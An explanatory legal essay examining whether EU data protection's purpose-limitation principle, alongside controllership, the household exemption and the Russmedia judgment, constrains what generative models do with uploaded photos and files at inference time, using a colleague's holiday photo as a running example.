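# Can purpose limitation in data protection law constrain what generative models do with uploaded inputs?

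## What the law requires and what happens to an uploaded file

Purpose limitation, a principle of data protection law, requires anyone who collects information about people to do so for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and forbids later uses that are incompatible with those purposes. The idea goes back to worries about electronic data banks in the early 1970s. *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013), by the Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection, traces it to a 1973 Council of Europe resolution. The resolution required private operators of data banks to have "appropriate authorisation" before using stored information for another purpose. Later instruments have kept versions of this rule.

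A generative model produces text, images or other content in response to a request. Users can also give it files, such as photographs, contracts, medical letters or screenshots of a family chat, and decide on the spot what should happen to them. Often the file is about somebody else, the depicted person, who may not know about the upload and had no say in it. All this happens at inference time, when a trained model processes an input and produces an output. Much of the legal writing on AI and purpose limitation is about the earlier training period, when developers feed a model the data from which it learns.

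A user might save a colleague's holiday photo from a social network and upload it to a chatbot that can edit images. The user asks the chatbot to brighten the picture, then name the place it shows, guess at the colleague's health and, finally, show the colleague undressed. The last output would be a sexualised deepfake, a generated or altered image that shows a real, identifiable person in a sexual way. Most regulatory decisions on uploads so far concern such images. Few people would object to the first request or defend the last, but whether the other two are acceptable depends on why the user asks and what happens to the answer. The place name might settle a bet about a beach or help a stalker, and a remark about a mole on the shoulder might be meant kindly or end up with the colleague's employer.

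### Personal data, processing and the controller

The main statute in the European Union is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It applies to the processing of personal data, meaning "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Information can be personal data without including a name. According to the European Commission's public guide, *Application of the GDPR*, separate pieces of information also qualify if together they can lead to a particular person.

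A provider, the company that runs the model and offers it to users, will seldom know whose face is in an uploaded picture. The picture can still be personal data, because the test of identifiability covers every means that the provider or someone else is reasonably likely to use to identify the person. *AI Meets the GDPR* (2025), a book chapter on how the Regulation applies to AI systems, illustrates the test with *Breyer*, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a changing internet address was personal data for a website operator. The operator could not link the address to a person by itself, but German law gave it a way to obtain the missing information from the internet service provider, for instance after a cyberattack. The holiday photo is an easier case because the user knows the colleague, the social network profile probably carries a name, and the user may well type that name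 into the request.

Personal data can also be false. The definition includes opinions and assessments, and the GDPR obliges controllers to correct or erase inaccurate personal data, which would make little sense if the law didn't cover false information. A wrong guess about the colleague's health is therefore still personal data about the colleague, and so is an invented image of the colleague's body. *Generative AI and the EUDPR* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor's guidance for the EU's own institutions, lists both prompts and the inferences a model returns among the places where personal data can appear.

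The GDPR defines "processing" just as broadly, as any operation on personal data. Its examples include collection, storage, use, erasure and "adaptation or alteration", so brightening the picture and undressing the person in it both count. The Regulation has a narrower term, profiling, for automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their health or location. The second and third requests seem to come close to profiling. But profiling is not unlawful in itself, so classifying the requests that way would not settle whether the chatbot may answer them.

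The controller, whoever "determines the purposes and means" of the processing, is responsible for all this. Whether that is the user, the provider or both is disputed, and the answer has large consequences, partly because of the household exemption. Under this exemption, the GDPR does not apply to processing by a natural person in the course of a purely personal or household activity. A user who brightens a picture for a private album can probably rely on it, but a company cannot because it is not a natural person.

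The EU is negotiating the definitions as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that revises parts of the GDPR. The member states' governments announced their joint position on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want to keep the existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The final text depends on talks with the European Parliament.

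### Fairness, purpose limitation and data minimisation

Three of the principles in Article 5(1) of the GDPR apply directly to uploads. Point (a) requires controllers to process personal data "lawfully, fairly and in a transparent manner". Point (b), purpose limitation, allows collection only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and rules out any later processing that conflicts with them. Point (c), data minimisation, limits controllers to data that are "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for their purposes. Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for complying with these principles and for being able to demonstrate compliance.

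The GDPR does not define fairness, but it pairs it with transparency. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Principles of Data Protection* explains transparency to mean that people should be able to see that someone is collecting, using or consulting data about them, and to what extent. Some other laws have a rule of fair collection, which requires organisations to obtain personal data by lawful and fair means. The GDPR has no separate rule in those words and covers collection under its general fairness principle. The colleague in the example does not learn of the upload, which raises a transparency problem whichever request follows.

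Purpose limitation has two parts. The first requires the controller to have a specified, explicit and legitimate purpose. According to the Article 29 Working Party, a purpose is specified if it is defined precisely enough to show which processing it covers and which safeguards it needs. It is explicit if the controller states it clearly and hides no other purpose behind it. Whether it is legitimate depends on data protection rules and on other law, such as the law against discrimination. The Working Party adds that a stated purpose may differ from the one a controller actually pursues, and that compliance is judged against the actual purpose. On that reading, a provider cannot establish compliance through well-drafted terms of service alone.

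The second part forbids incompatible use but allows some new uses. Funta and Kohlenz (2026), in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR*, read the provision as two successive steps. The controller first asks whether the new processing has a different purpose from the original one. The second step, required only if the purposes differ, is to ask whether they are compatible under the five-factor test in Article 6(4). *AI Meets the GDPR* gives a simple example of incompatible use, in which a shop collects a postal address to deliver a parcel and then uses it for marketing.

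The Working Party wrote its opinion about the GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive, but the purpose limitation principle has hardly changed since. The main complaint is still that its wording is very open. National practice diverged under the directive. Belgium in certain cases asked what people could reasonably expect, Germany and the Netherlands used balancing tests, and the United Kingdom and Greece tied incompatibility closely to fairness and transparency. Purpose limitation and fairness can thus overlap in practice, and a decision based on fairness may address much of what purpose limitation would.

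The Working Party states explicitly that purpose limitation continues to apply to data that someone has made public, so a photo on a social network is not free for any use. Regulators took the same view when they acted against Clearview AI, a company that scraped images and videos from the internet to build a face-recognition search engine and had police forces among its clients. The Italian, Greek, French and British authorities fined it, and the Austrian authority issued a similar decision without a fine. According to *AI Meets the GDPR*, all five pointed to the intrusiveness of the processing, the number of people in the database and the lack of any relationship between those people and the company, which meant that they could not have expected such a use. Clearview gathered the pictures itself, on a vast scale and for its own product, whereas here one user gives a chatbot one photo. In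 both cases, however, purpose limitation still applies to a photo after it has been published. The amended British version of Article 5 also expressly covers data that a controller receives through a third person, since it applies to collection "whether from the data subject or otherwise".

Data minimisation limits processing to what the purpose requires. The EDPS tells institutions to avoid indiscriminate processing and to check first whether synthetic or anonymised data would do. A system asked to brighten the holiday photo may use its pixels but has no reason to work out who is in it or where the beach is. The Article 29 Working Party holds that a controller pursuing several purposes must meet such requirements separately for each. If the four requests are separate purposes, each has its own limit on what the system may draw from the file, but treating them all as one purpose, "answering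 the user", makes the limit much looser.

### Similar rules outside the EU

These principles are not unique to Europe. The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy economies, first adopted its *Guidelines Governing the Protection of Privacy and Transborder Flows of Personal Data* in 1980. Under the guidelines, whoever collects personal data should specify the purpose no later than the time of collection. They may also use the data for other purposes that are not incompatible with the original one. Any further use requires the person's consent or the authority of law.

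Canada's federal privacy statute for the private sector, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, lets an organisation collect, use or disclose personal information only if a reasonable person would find its purposes appropriate in the circumstances. This "appropriate purposes" rule applies to the purpose directly, without comparing it with an earlier one.

Australia's Privacy Act requires the organisations it covers to collect personal information only by "lawful and fair means". Hong Kong's Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance has much the same rule in its first data protection principle, and adds that the means must be fair in the circumstances of the case. Both rules cover how data is obtained, so how far they apply to a chatbot depends on whether a model collects information when it infers it from a photo.

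### From upload to answer

An uploaded file goes through a series of steps before the user receives an answer, most of them invisible to the user. The European Data Protection Board's *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (2025), an expert report that does not state the Board's official position, describes these steps for a service that a provider hosts on its own infrastructure.

The user starts the process by choosing a file and typing a request. The provider also shapes this step, because it designs the page or app, decides which files the system accepts and can place warnings or filters at the point of upload. The interface then sends the file and request to the provider's servers.

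The system then turns the input into numbers. It splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each into a list of numbers. For pictures, the EDPB report describes a separate encoder, and a connector that fits the encoder's output to the model. In many designs the encoder processes the whole picture without reference to the user's request, so its output can contain traces of the beach, the face and the mole on the shoulder. This is in tension with data minimisation, although a provider could answer that the model cannot brighten or describe a picture it has not processed.

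The system then combines the encoded file with the user's request, any earlier conversation and the system instructions, in which the provider sets out how the model should behave. The user usually does not see these instructions. The model receives all of this as a single input. The pixels contain no record that the colleague posted the picture for friends or that they never agreed to the upload.

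Then the model computes an answer. For text, it gives every possible next token a score, converts the scores into probabilities, selects a token and repeats until the answer is complete. For an edited picture, the system either generates the image with the same model or passes the job to a separate image generator. The system produces the place name, the diagnosis and the naked body from patterns learned in training, not by looking up a stored fact about the colleague, so they can be wrong and still look convincing.

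An input filter can stop a request before it reaches the model, and an output filter can hold back an answer before it reaches the user. The EDPB report recommends both, but concedes that no foolproof defence exists against jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get around a system's restrictions. Filters also matter legally because Article 25 of the GDPR requires data protection by design, so controllers must build data protection principles into a system's technical and organisational measures.

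The provider may still hold the file after answering the user. It can log the request and the response to look for errors, and it may add them to a training dataset, often after trying to anonymise them. The EDPB report lists the lack of a retention policy among the risks, since a provider without one could store uploads indefinitely. The provider has little control over what the user does with the output, whether that is deleting it or posting it in the office chat.

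The user chooses the file, makes the request and decides what to do with the answer, while the provider controls nearly everything in between. If another company builds an app on the provider's model, it can add its own instructions and filters, so the three parties share control. A user can also download a model with open weights, meaning that its trained parameters are public, and run it at home, where no provider sees or filters the request.

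On a hosted service, the four requests about the holiday photo all take the same route. The file is the same each time, and the system instructions usually are too. The requests differ in the user's words and in what the model then does with the picture. Applying a rule about purposes means comparing those words with something, and the obvious candidate is the provider's declared purpose. The EDPS wants a specific purpose for every stage of a system's life, but acknowledges that the open-ended nature of generative systems makes this hard, especially during development. One of its examples is a tool for translating documents. Asking such a tool to guess at the health of someone in a document would clearly depart from its purpose. A general chatbot's purpose is to answer whatever its users ask, so all four requests fall within it.

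"Answering prompts" may be too vague to count as a purpose. Funta and Kohlenz raise this doubt about "machine learning", because people must be able to foresee the nature and extent of the processing. The colleague's reason for posting the picture would distinguish the requests better. So might contextual integrity, the theory that a flow of information is appropriate when it follows the norms of the context it came from. Either way, the system would have to work out within seconds something that the file does not record. If it is too lax, it will edit photos to undress people, and if it is too strict, it will refuse lawful and harmless requests such as brightening a beach, which engineers call over-refusal. It is unclear whether one legal principle can distinguish these four requests while the model is running.

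## Whose purpose counts: the user's, the provider's or the depicted person's

The GDPR ties purposes to controllers, but users write prompts for their own purposes. Up to four parties may have different purposes for a single upload. Suppose a user uploads a colleague's holiday photo. The colleague posted it to show friends, while the user wants to settle a bet about the beach or to humiliate the colleague. The provider runs the chatbot to earn money, and a business that builds a photo-editing app on the provider's model wants to attract its own customers.

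The provider may also use the file in ways that the user never considers. *El uso de imágenes de terceros en sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), mentions keeping the system secure, detecting misuse, evaluating quality and improving the service.

When a user uploads a colleague's photo only to brighten it, the purposes of the user, the colleague, the provider and the app hardly conflict. When the user wants to see the colleague undressed, the user's purpose conflicts with the colleague's, yet the provider is still "answering prompts" and the app is still "editing photos". The legal result can therefore depend on whose purpose is used as the standard.

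The colleague does not decide why or how the chatbot processes the photo and so is not a controller. The reason for posting the photo matters only indirectly, as a standard for judging what others do. According to the AEPD, sharing a photo once in a messaging group or on a social network does not give general permission to load it into AI tools, transform it or spread the result. The further a use moves from the original context, and the less control the depicted person has over it, the stronger its legal justification must be. Under the GDPR, the controller is responsible for that justification.

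### The controller test

Who counts as the controller depends on the facts, and a contract does not necessarily settle it. The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, looks for the party with "genuine, real-life influence and control" over why and how the processing happens, as it explains in *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, a consultation paper setting out its emerging thinking. Controllers take the overarching decisions, such as which types of data to use and what for. A processor acts on behalf of a controller and on its documented instructions, although it may make day-to-day choices, for instance about hardware.

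Two or more parties can be joint controllers if they determine the purposes and means together. Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, points out that this does not require a joint decision and that their responsibility may be unequal.

In the holiday photo case, the user decides what the file is for, while the provider controls most of the means, from the choice of model to the storage period. The ICO considers a developer that runs its own consumer chatbot a controller for "a lot of the processing activities" at that stage, a phrase that leaves open which activities are covered. It also warns against grouping activities that serve different objectives. A provider that keeps the photo to improve its model is plainly a controller for that use. Its role is less clear for the edit itself, which the user requested and the provider's system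 carried out.

### The household exemption

This uncertainty matters most when the user is a private individual who can rely on the household exemption in Article 2(2)(c) of the GDPR. Recital 18, part of the preamble that guides interpretation, describes household activity as having no connection to a professional or commercial activity, with correspondence and social networking as possible examples. It adds that the Regulation still applies to "controllers or processors which provide the means for processing personal data" for such activities.

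A provider therefore cannot rely on its user's exemption. But the recital does not specify whether the provider is a controller or a processor, and only controllers are responsible for purpose limitation under Article 5(2). If the chatbot provider were merely a processor for an exempt user, nobody would be responsible for the purpose of the edit, because the Regulation would not apply to the user and the provider would have only a processor's narrower duties, such as keeping the photo secure. Purpose limitation thus covers private uploads only if the provider counts as a sole or joint controller.

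A user who asks about the beach to settle a bet among friends is probably exempt, like the user who brightens the photo for a private album. A guess about the colleague's health may also be exempt while the user keeps it private, but is unlikely to be once the user sends it to the colleague's employer. The exemption depends on the kind of activity and does not mention harm, so it might even cover a user who creates a sexualised deepfake and shows it to nobody. The AEPD says that many uses of other people's images fall outside data protection law when they are strictly personal or domestic, with no professional side and no circulation beyond that setting. Other laws can still apply, including the criminal code and the rights to honour and to one's own image.

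### Warnings and penalties for users

Two authorities have addressed users directly. Italy's Garante per la protezione dei dati personali adopted a formal warning on 18 December 2025, *Avvertimento nei confronti degli utilizzatori dei servizi di generazione di contenuti multimediali* (2026). It addresses everyone who, as a controller or processor, uses services that generate content from the real voices or images of third persons. The Garante warns that these users are likely to break the law if they have no valid legal basis or do not clearly inform the depicted people beforehand.

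The warning covers far more than sexual images. The Garante worried that deepfakes can attribute words and ideas to people who never expressed them, and it mentions fraud, defamation and impersonation. It acknowledges the household exemption without saying where it ends. Its order cites Article 5(1)(a), on lawfulness, fairness and transparency, and the rules on legal bases and sensitive data, but does not mention purpose limitation. The warning therefore supports a duty of fairness towards the depicted person more directly than a test of the user's purpose.

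The AEPD's January 2026 guidance starts earlier, at the upload. Loading someone's image into an AI system is processing of personal data, whatever the purpose and however trivial the use, even if nobody ever sees the result. The agency describes several risks from that moment on. The depicted person loses control of the image to an outside company, copies may remain on its systems, and the software may detect faces and generate metadata. Some tools also extract a person's features so that they can appear consistently in many new pictures. The depicted person usually doesn't know which service has the photo, so they can't ask it to delete the photo.

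The agency accepts, however, that many trivial or humorous uses have no legal relevance, and that a risk factor such as humiliation or the involvement of a child does not automatically amount to an infringement. Businesses have no household exemption, and the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) advises them to treat any upload of a person's image to an AI tool as handling personal data and to put basic safeguards in place.

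Spain has also fined an individual over AI-generated nude images of girls in the south-western town of Almendralejo. The AEPD began to investigate the images in September 2023. It later imposed a fine of €2,000, which it reduced to €1,200 after the offender admitted responsibility and paid voluntarily, according to The Star's *Spain issues fine for AI-generated sexual images of minors* (2025). Spanish media called the fine the first financial penalty in Europe for this type of content. In a separate criminal case, a court in Badajoz had given 15 minors a year's probation for creating or distributing the images, according to The Irish Times' *Spain issues fine for AI-generated sexual images in landmark sanction* (2025).

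In another case, a 13-year-old boy had sent a faked nude of a girl over WhatsApp, made from an image in a story on her Instagram profile. The AEPD held in its *Resolución de procedimiento de apercibimiento* that the boy was the controller because he had determined the purposes and means of spreading the picture. He had no legal basis for doing so under Article 6(1). Because of his age, the agency issued a reprimand instead of a fine.

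That decision is strong evidence that a private individual, even a child, can be a controller. The agency did not discuss the household exemption in it, although the boy's parent had said that the picture was never published on a social network. In both cases the agency penalised the distribution of the image, so neither establishes that a private user breaks data protection law merely by uploading a photo. In February 2024 the agency had also opened an investigation into ClothOff, an app that removes clothes from people in photographs, which it closed with its *Resolución de archivo de actuaciones*.

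### A client's file at work

If an employee of a law firm uploads a client's file and asks for a summary, the household exemption does not apply because the activity is professional. The ICO uses almost the same example and, as the first step of its analysis, readily concludes that the firm is a controller. The firm has decided to use a language model to solve a business problem, for internal work on documents that may contain personal data about clients and third parties. The employee ordinarily acts on the firm's behalf.

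The provider's role depends on how much influence the firm using the model really has. According to the ICO, a provider that runs the model on its own cloud may be a processor if it follows the firm's instructions and the firm has meaningful influence over the overarching decisions. Otherwise, the ICO says, the two may be joint controllers because their purposes and means are "inextricably linked".

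The ICO expects joint control to be common. With a closed-access model, whose inner workings the developer does not release, the customer often can't understand or change the decisions that shape the processing. The developer has already chosen the training data and architecture, which partly determine what happens to the client's file later. A firm in this position should ask for the information it needs, or recognise that it lacks control over some of the processing and identify who has it. The ICO's consultation paper is not binding, but its reasoning is persuasive, because a small firm that accepts standard terms and cannot inspect the model is hardly instructing the provider in any real sense.

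Joint control over the summary does not allow the provider to use the file for any purpose it chooses. If the provider is instead a processor, the ICO says that it may not train its general model on the inputs unless the customer agrees to a transfer between separate controllers, because later training is a different purpose. An employee who uses a private chatbot account weakens the firm's position further. The work is still professional, but the consumer terms the employee accepted may govern the file, and the firm may not know about the upload.

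The client's purpose, obtaining legal advice, is easier to establish than the colleague's reason for posting a holiday photo. The firm already had a relationship with the client and a purpose for holding the file before anyone typed a prompt. Third parties mentioned in the file, such as a witness or a former spouse, are in a weaker position because they may never have given the firm anything.

### The *Russmedia* judgment

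In *Russmedia*, decided on 2 December 2025, the EU's highest court considered a platform's responsibility for what its users do with other people's data. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), gives the facts. In August 2018 an unidentified person placed an advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace owned by Russmedia Digital. It falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, and included her telephone number and photographs of her. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her request, but it had already appeared on other websites. A court in Cluj-Napoca awarded her €7,000. A higher court then found for the company because it was a "mere hosting service", and the next appeal court asked the Court of Justice for guidance.

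The Court of Justice held that Russmedia and the user who had placed the advertisement were joint controllers of the personal data in it. The user had written the text and chosen the photographs, but the public could see them only because of the marketplace. According to Woods, the Court also relied on Russmedia allowing anonymous advertisements and setting the parameters for their dissemination. The company's terms let it copy, modify and distribute what users posted and pass it to partners, so it was not publishing solely on the user's behalf. *Are Operators of Online Marketplaces Responsible for User Content Under the GDPR?* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Orrick, gives these terms as the ground for finding that Russmedia had a decisive influence.

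Under the operative part of the judgment, reproduced on the EU fundamental rights agency's page *CJEU Case C-492/23* (FRA, 2025), the operator must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data before it publishes them. Sensitive data are the special categories in Article 9 of the GDPR, such as information about health or sex life, and include false claims about someone's sex life. The operator must then check whether the advertiser is the person the data describe. If not, it must refuse publication unless the person described has explicitly consented or another exception applies. It must also take security measures against copying, and it cannot rely on EU law's immunity for hosting services to avoid these duties.

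The Court derived all this from accountability, data protection by design and security. Its finding on control also determines who must comply with purpose limitation, although the ruling was not based on that principle.

### From publishing an advertisement to transforming a photo

One argument for applying the same reasoning to a model that transforms an upload is that the Court set a low bar for being a controller. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) struggled to think of any platform for user content that would not qualify. Woods notes that the Court seems to have listed Russmedia's activities as alternatives, so one of them might be enough. A provider also arguably does more than the marketplace did, because Russmedia displayed an advertisement that a user had composed, whereas the provider's model generates the image of the undressed colleague.

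Monitoring is also a smaller obstacle for hosted models. Keller (2026), in *Seven Arguments for Limiting Russmedia’s Reach in European Courts*, objects that a platform can find the worst content only by examining a much larger body of uploads. A hosted model already has to process every upload to answer the request, so a safety check adds less processing.

The main argument against extension is that *Russmedia* concerned publication. The Court stressed that people can copy material from the open internet, after which it may be impossible to erase. A chatbot normally returns its answer to one user, and any publication comes later and often on another service. Hamburg's data protection authority says in *Praxisfolgen des Russmedia-Urteils* (2026) that the duties apply only to platforms on which users can publish content themselves. A chatbot that is built into a social network and posts its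 pictures publicly would be much closer to the marketplace in *Russmedia* than one that answers in a private window.

Even for social networks, the authority generally opposes checks before publication on private accounts, because delays and wrongful blocking would restrict freedom of expression, though it accepts them for purely commercial accounts. After a complaint, it would require a platform that is a controller to remove the unlawful post and take measures against recognisably identical ones. This can extend beyond sensitive data to other serious violations, such as gross insults or defamation. For a chatbot, a comparable duty might be to block further edits of the colleague's photo once the colleague has reported a deepfake.

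The restriction to sensitive data also limits how far *Russmedia* could apply to the four requests. Woods regards non-consensual intimate images as clearly sensitive, and a guess about the colleague's health would be health data. Brightening the picture or naming the beach would usually involve neither. The photo may contain nothing sensitive until the model acts on it, so the system would have to check the request and the output as well as the file.

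Checking whether the user is the person in the photo would also be awkward, because a provider might have to demand identity documents or compare faces, and so collect more personal data about everyone. Even for ordinary platforms, Woods questions how much verification would be enough and whether users could stay anonymous.

Keller lists other ways to limit the ruling, such as confining it to sites with unusually broad terms of service or invoking the rights to expression and information, which the Court did not discuss. She finds none of them entirely convincing on its own. The question is more open in the United Kingdom, where courts may consider the Court's post-2020 decisions but are not bound by them. The finding on control seems easier to transfer to generative models than the specific duties, because those duties depend heavily on publication and sensitive data.

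### The argument that a provider only supplies a tool

A provider can still reply that it only supplies a tool. The maker of a photo editor is not responsible for every picture its customers alter. The user knows the reason for the request, and the provider often can't see it. If the provider deletes the photo immediately after responding, it may also say that it had no purpose of its own beyond providing the service.

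The ICO accepts one version of this argument, that a developer may have no role in the processing if it has "merely produced" a product that others decide to use. The clearest case is a model that a user downloads and runs at home, where the colleague's photo never reaches the developer. The ICO also considers third parties who modify such models on their own computers likely to be separate controllers. When developers train and release a model, they still have to consider that they will have no control over later uses and cannot take the model back.

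The argument is much weaker for a hosted service. The photo travels to the provider's servers, the provider's model alters it and the provider decides which requests to refuse. Many providers also have the additional purposes the AEPD describes. The Court of Justice was not persuaded by the appeal court's description of Russmedia as a mere host, and Canada's privacy regulator, in its finding against the chatbot Grok, rejected the argument that users are responsible. European authorities have issued orders against image services themselves. Even in its warning to users, the Garante tells providers to take data protection into account from the design stage.

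Treating the provider as a joint controller would not make it answerable for everything its users do. Keller quotes the Court's statement that appropriate measures depend on the context and purposes of the processing and on "the likelihood and severity of the risks". A provider cannot tell whether a user wants the name of a beach to settle a bet or to stalk someone. But it can foresee that some people will ask an image editor to undress others, and those users usually state what they want in the request. The tool argument is therefore weak for the deepfake and stronger for the place name, where the household exemption may also protect the person who knows the purpose.

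## Testing a request against the original purpose

When someone uploads the colleague's holiday photo to a chatbot, the request can be judged against two purposes, the provider's reason for accepting uploads and the colleague's reason for posting the picture. The colleague's purpose is narrower than the provider's vague written one, but it has to be inferred from the circumstances.

### How specific a purpose must be

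The Article 29 Working Party cites "improving users' experience", marketing, IT security and future research as examples of purposes that are usually too vague without further detail. "Answering the user's request" seems similarly vague. But the Working Party also discusses a retail bank whose terms say that it processes clients' data to provide "the financial services requested", and considers this clear enough for most clients to understand the basic scope. A chatbot provider could argue that its own wording is clear enough for the same reason, since the customer chooses the service in both cases.

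The comparison with a bank is imperfect because banks offer a limited and familiar range of services, so a client who applies for a mortgage can guess what the bank will do with a payslip. The Working Party also expects the bank to define its purposes more specifically in its internal procedures, so that it can apply the right safeguards. Most importantly, the client knows what they requested, while the colleague in the photo made no request and can't learn anything from a purpose that refers to someone else's.

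A provider could respond by dividing its purpose into parts. The Working Party accepts an overall purpose that covers several related operations, such as verifying a claimant's identity and checking eligibility when handling a benefit claim. But it warns controllers against using one broad purpose to justify activities only remotely related to the initial one. A provider might therefore list image editing, image description, translation and summarising under "answering requests". Image editing would still cover both brightening a photo and removing someone's clothes, so the provider would also need to set limits on each function, such as excluding sexual images of real people.

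The ICO's *Generative AI second call for evidence*, a consultation paper on purpose limitation, treats developing a generative model and building an application on it as different purposes, which an organisation must document separately. A developer that states its purpose only as "developing a generative AI model" will struggle to explain why it needs particular types of data. The ICO expects purposes to become easier to specify closer to deployment, when a company knows what its application is for. This is true of a tool that answers customer emails but less true of a general-purpose chatbot, which the ICO mentions as a possible application without explaining how narrowly the provider should describe its purpose.

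The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) takes a similar position in its consultation draft *Moving forward responsibly* (2025). Developers of foundation models, the general models on which others build applications, must give at least some context, such as what the model can do or whether they intend to sell it. Deployers, the organisations that use a model in their own operations or services, must set their purposes before processing personal data and tell the people concerned. The authority assumes that deployers usually have a direct relationship with those people and so cannot rely on the GDPR's exception for cases in which informing them would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. That assumption fits a user who uploads their own medical letter, but not the colleague, whom the provider has no obvious way of contacting.

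Broad purposes become a bigger problem with AI agents, which combine a generative model with tools and can carry out open-ended tasks. In its January 2026 report on agents, the ICO says one of the new risks is that organisations will set overly broad purposes to accommodate such tasks. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) advises clients to set a specific purpose for each processing activity and not to use an agent's open-ended abilities to justify a broad one. If a user asks an agent to "sort out my holiday photos", it might group them by face, work out where each was taken and check the dates against a calendar. The user mentioned none of these steps, so a purpose that merely repeats the request would not limit them.

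The purpose "answering the user's request" is probably specific enough for users to understand what the service does, but it is too broad to justify everything a model might do with a file about someone else.

### The five factors applied to the holiday photo

The colleague's purpose is more promising as a standard. Article 6(4) of the GDPR provides a test for comparing it with a new purpose, based on five factors: the link between the purposes, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the possible consequences and the safeguards. The list is not exhaustive, and strength on one factor can partly make up for weakness on another. A controller does not need the test if the person has consented to the new purpose or if certain laws provide for it. The Working Party recommended a very similar list in 2013, when a draft of the GDPR would have allowed incompatible uses if the controller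 found a new legal ground.

The Working Party wants a substantive assessment of how people would understand both purposes in context. Comparing only the wording would encourage controllers to draft purposes in ever more legalistic terms. In the photo example, we can suppose that the colleague posted the photo to show friends a holiday. We also have to assume that this purpose still counts after the upload, which is disputed.

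Brightening the photo is closely linked to the original purpose of sharing a holiday, because the result is still a holiday picture to look at. Naming the place is a natural next step for a curious friend, but less so for a stranger. Guessing at someone's health from the photo or digitally undressing them has no real connection with that purpose.

Context concerns what a reasonable person in the colleague's position would expect. In one of the Working Party's examples, a tour operator shares pictures of a trekking holiday with the participants for personal use, and two years later wants some of them for the company's website. The Working Party accepts this because the manager asks the people pictured and uses only photos of those who agree. In another example, a photo-sharing site that promised users control over their audience later claims a licence to use their photos for any purpose. The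 Working Party considers this incompatible and doubts that making users click "I accept" could make it compatible. The colleague does not know about the upload, so has had no chance to accept or refuse it.

A request can change the nature of the data. The Working Party describes a department store whose software predicts from customers' purchases which of them are pregnant. A father learns that his teenage daughter is pregnant after advertisements for baby products arrive at the family home. The purchases themselves were innocuous, and the Working Party attributes the problem to how the store combined them and used them for prediction. Guessing at the colleague's health from a mole on the shoulder raises the same concern.

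Consequences include fear, distress and decisions by other people, and uncertain effects count against compatibility. This matters most for the place name. Safeguards might include deleting the photo after the reply and disabling face recognition. These reduce the risks of an ordinary edit but do little about a deepfake, because the harm comes from the image the user receives.

| Factor | Brighten the picture | Name the place | Guess at health | Undress the colleague |
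|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link with the original purpose | Close | Moderate | None | None |
| Context and expectations | Unsurprising | Depends on who asks | Unexpected | Obviously objectionable |
| Nature of the data | Ordinary photo | Location, which needs some care | Health data, even if the guess is wrong | Intimate image, probably sensitive data |
| Possible consequences | Slight | Anything from none to stalking | Embarrassment or trouble at work | Humiliation and harassment, hard to undo once the image spreads |
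| Safeguards that could help | Deletion after the reply | Naming a region instead of the exact beach | The colleague's explicit consent | The colleague's explicit consent |
| Likely result | Compatible | Uncertain | Incompatible | Incompatible |

The cases at the two ends of the table need little analysis. According to the Working Party, a use is very likely to be incompatible if a reasonable person would find it unexpected and obviously inappropriate. The place name is the difficult case because the answer depends on who is asking and why. The health guess would probably fail the test even if the user were worried about the mole, but a chatbot could still explain in general terms when a mole needs a doctor's attention.

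The test is easier to apply to the law firm that uploads a client's file. The firm collected the file to give legal advice, and a summary for the lawyer on the case serves that purpose. This is like the Working Party's example of a retailer that uses a customer's address every week to deliver a box of vegetables, which is obviously compatible with the original purpose. If the firm instead asked the model to search its files for clients who might buy another service, the request would be closer to the retailer's plan to send personalised offers for dairy products, which requires further analysis.

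### Further use or a new collection

It matters legally that the firm already holds the file, because Article 6(4) is written for a controller that has data for one purpose and wants to use them for another. A chatbot provider has usually never held the colleague's photo before the user uploads it, so the compatibility test may not apply to the provider's answer in the way the table implies.

One view is that the upload is a further use of data that the colleague originally shared with friends. Article 5(1)(b) refers to data "collected" for a purpose without specifying who collected them. The Working Party treats every operation after collection as further processing, and it applies the compatibility test when data pass to someone else. In one of its examples, a doctor gives details of recently discharged patients to his wife, a travel agent, who sends the patients offers for recuperative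 breaks. The Working Party counts the transfer itself as a reason for finding the use incompatible. If the original purpose stopped applying after a transfer, a controller could avoid purpose limitation by having someone else carry out the new use.

The example supports this view less firmly than it first appears to. The doctor collected the data and is responsible for disclosing them. In the photo case, the user passes the data on, and the household exemption may protect the user. The provider would have to comply with a purpose it did not set, even though it cannot see the post.

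The alternative is to treat the upload as a new collection by the provider. That collection needs its own specified purpose and legal basis. Article 14 of the GDPR fits this view well. It covers data that a controller obtains from someone other than the person the data describe, and it requires the controller to tell that person about any purpose "other than that for which the personal data were obtained". This wording compares the new purpose with the controller's own purpose when it obtained the data.

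Recital 50 also supports the new-collection view. Under the recital, compatible further processing needs no separate legal basis, so a chatbot provider that counted as a further user could edit strangers' photos without any legal basis of its own, as long as the edit was compatible. Lawmakers probably did not intend this. A defender of the further-use view could reply that the Working Party had required both compatibility and a legal basis under the earlier directive, and that the recital applies only to a controller that already has a basis for collection.

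If the upload is a new collection, the compatibility test has almost no role when the provider fulfils the request, because that is the purpose for which it collected the photo. The test becomes relevant again if the provider keeps the photo to train a model. Until then, other requirements have to protect the colleague.

The provider must first find a legal basis. Its contract with the user can't provide one, because the contract basis applies only when the person described by the data is a party to the contract. The user can't consent on the colleague's behalf either. The provider would probably have to rely on legitimate interests and weigh them against the colleague's interests and rights, taking the colleague's reasonable expectations into account. To process the health guess, it would also need an exception to the ban on processing sensitive data, and would struggle to find one without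 the colleague's explicit consent.

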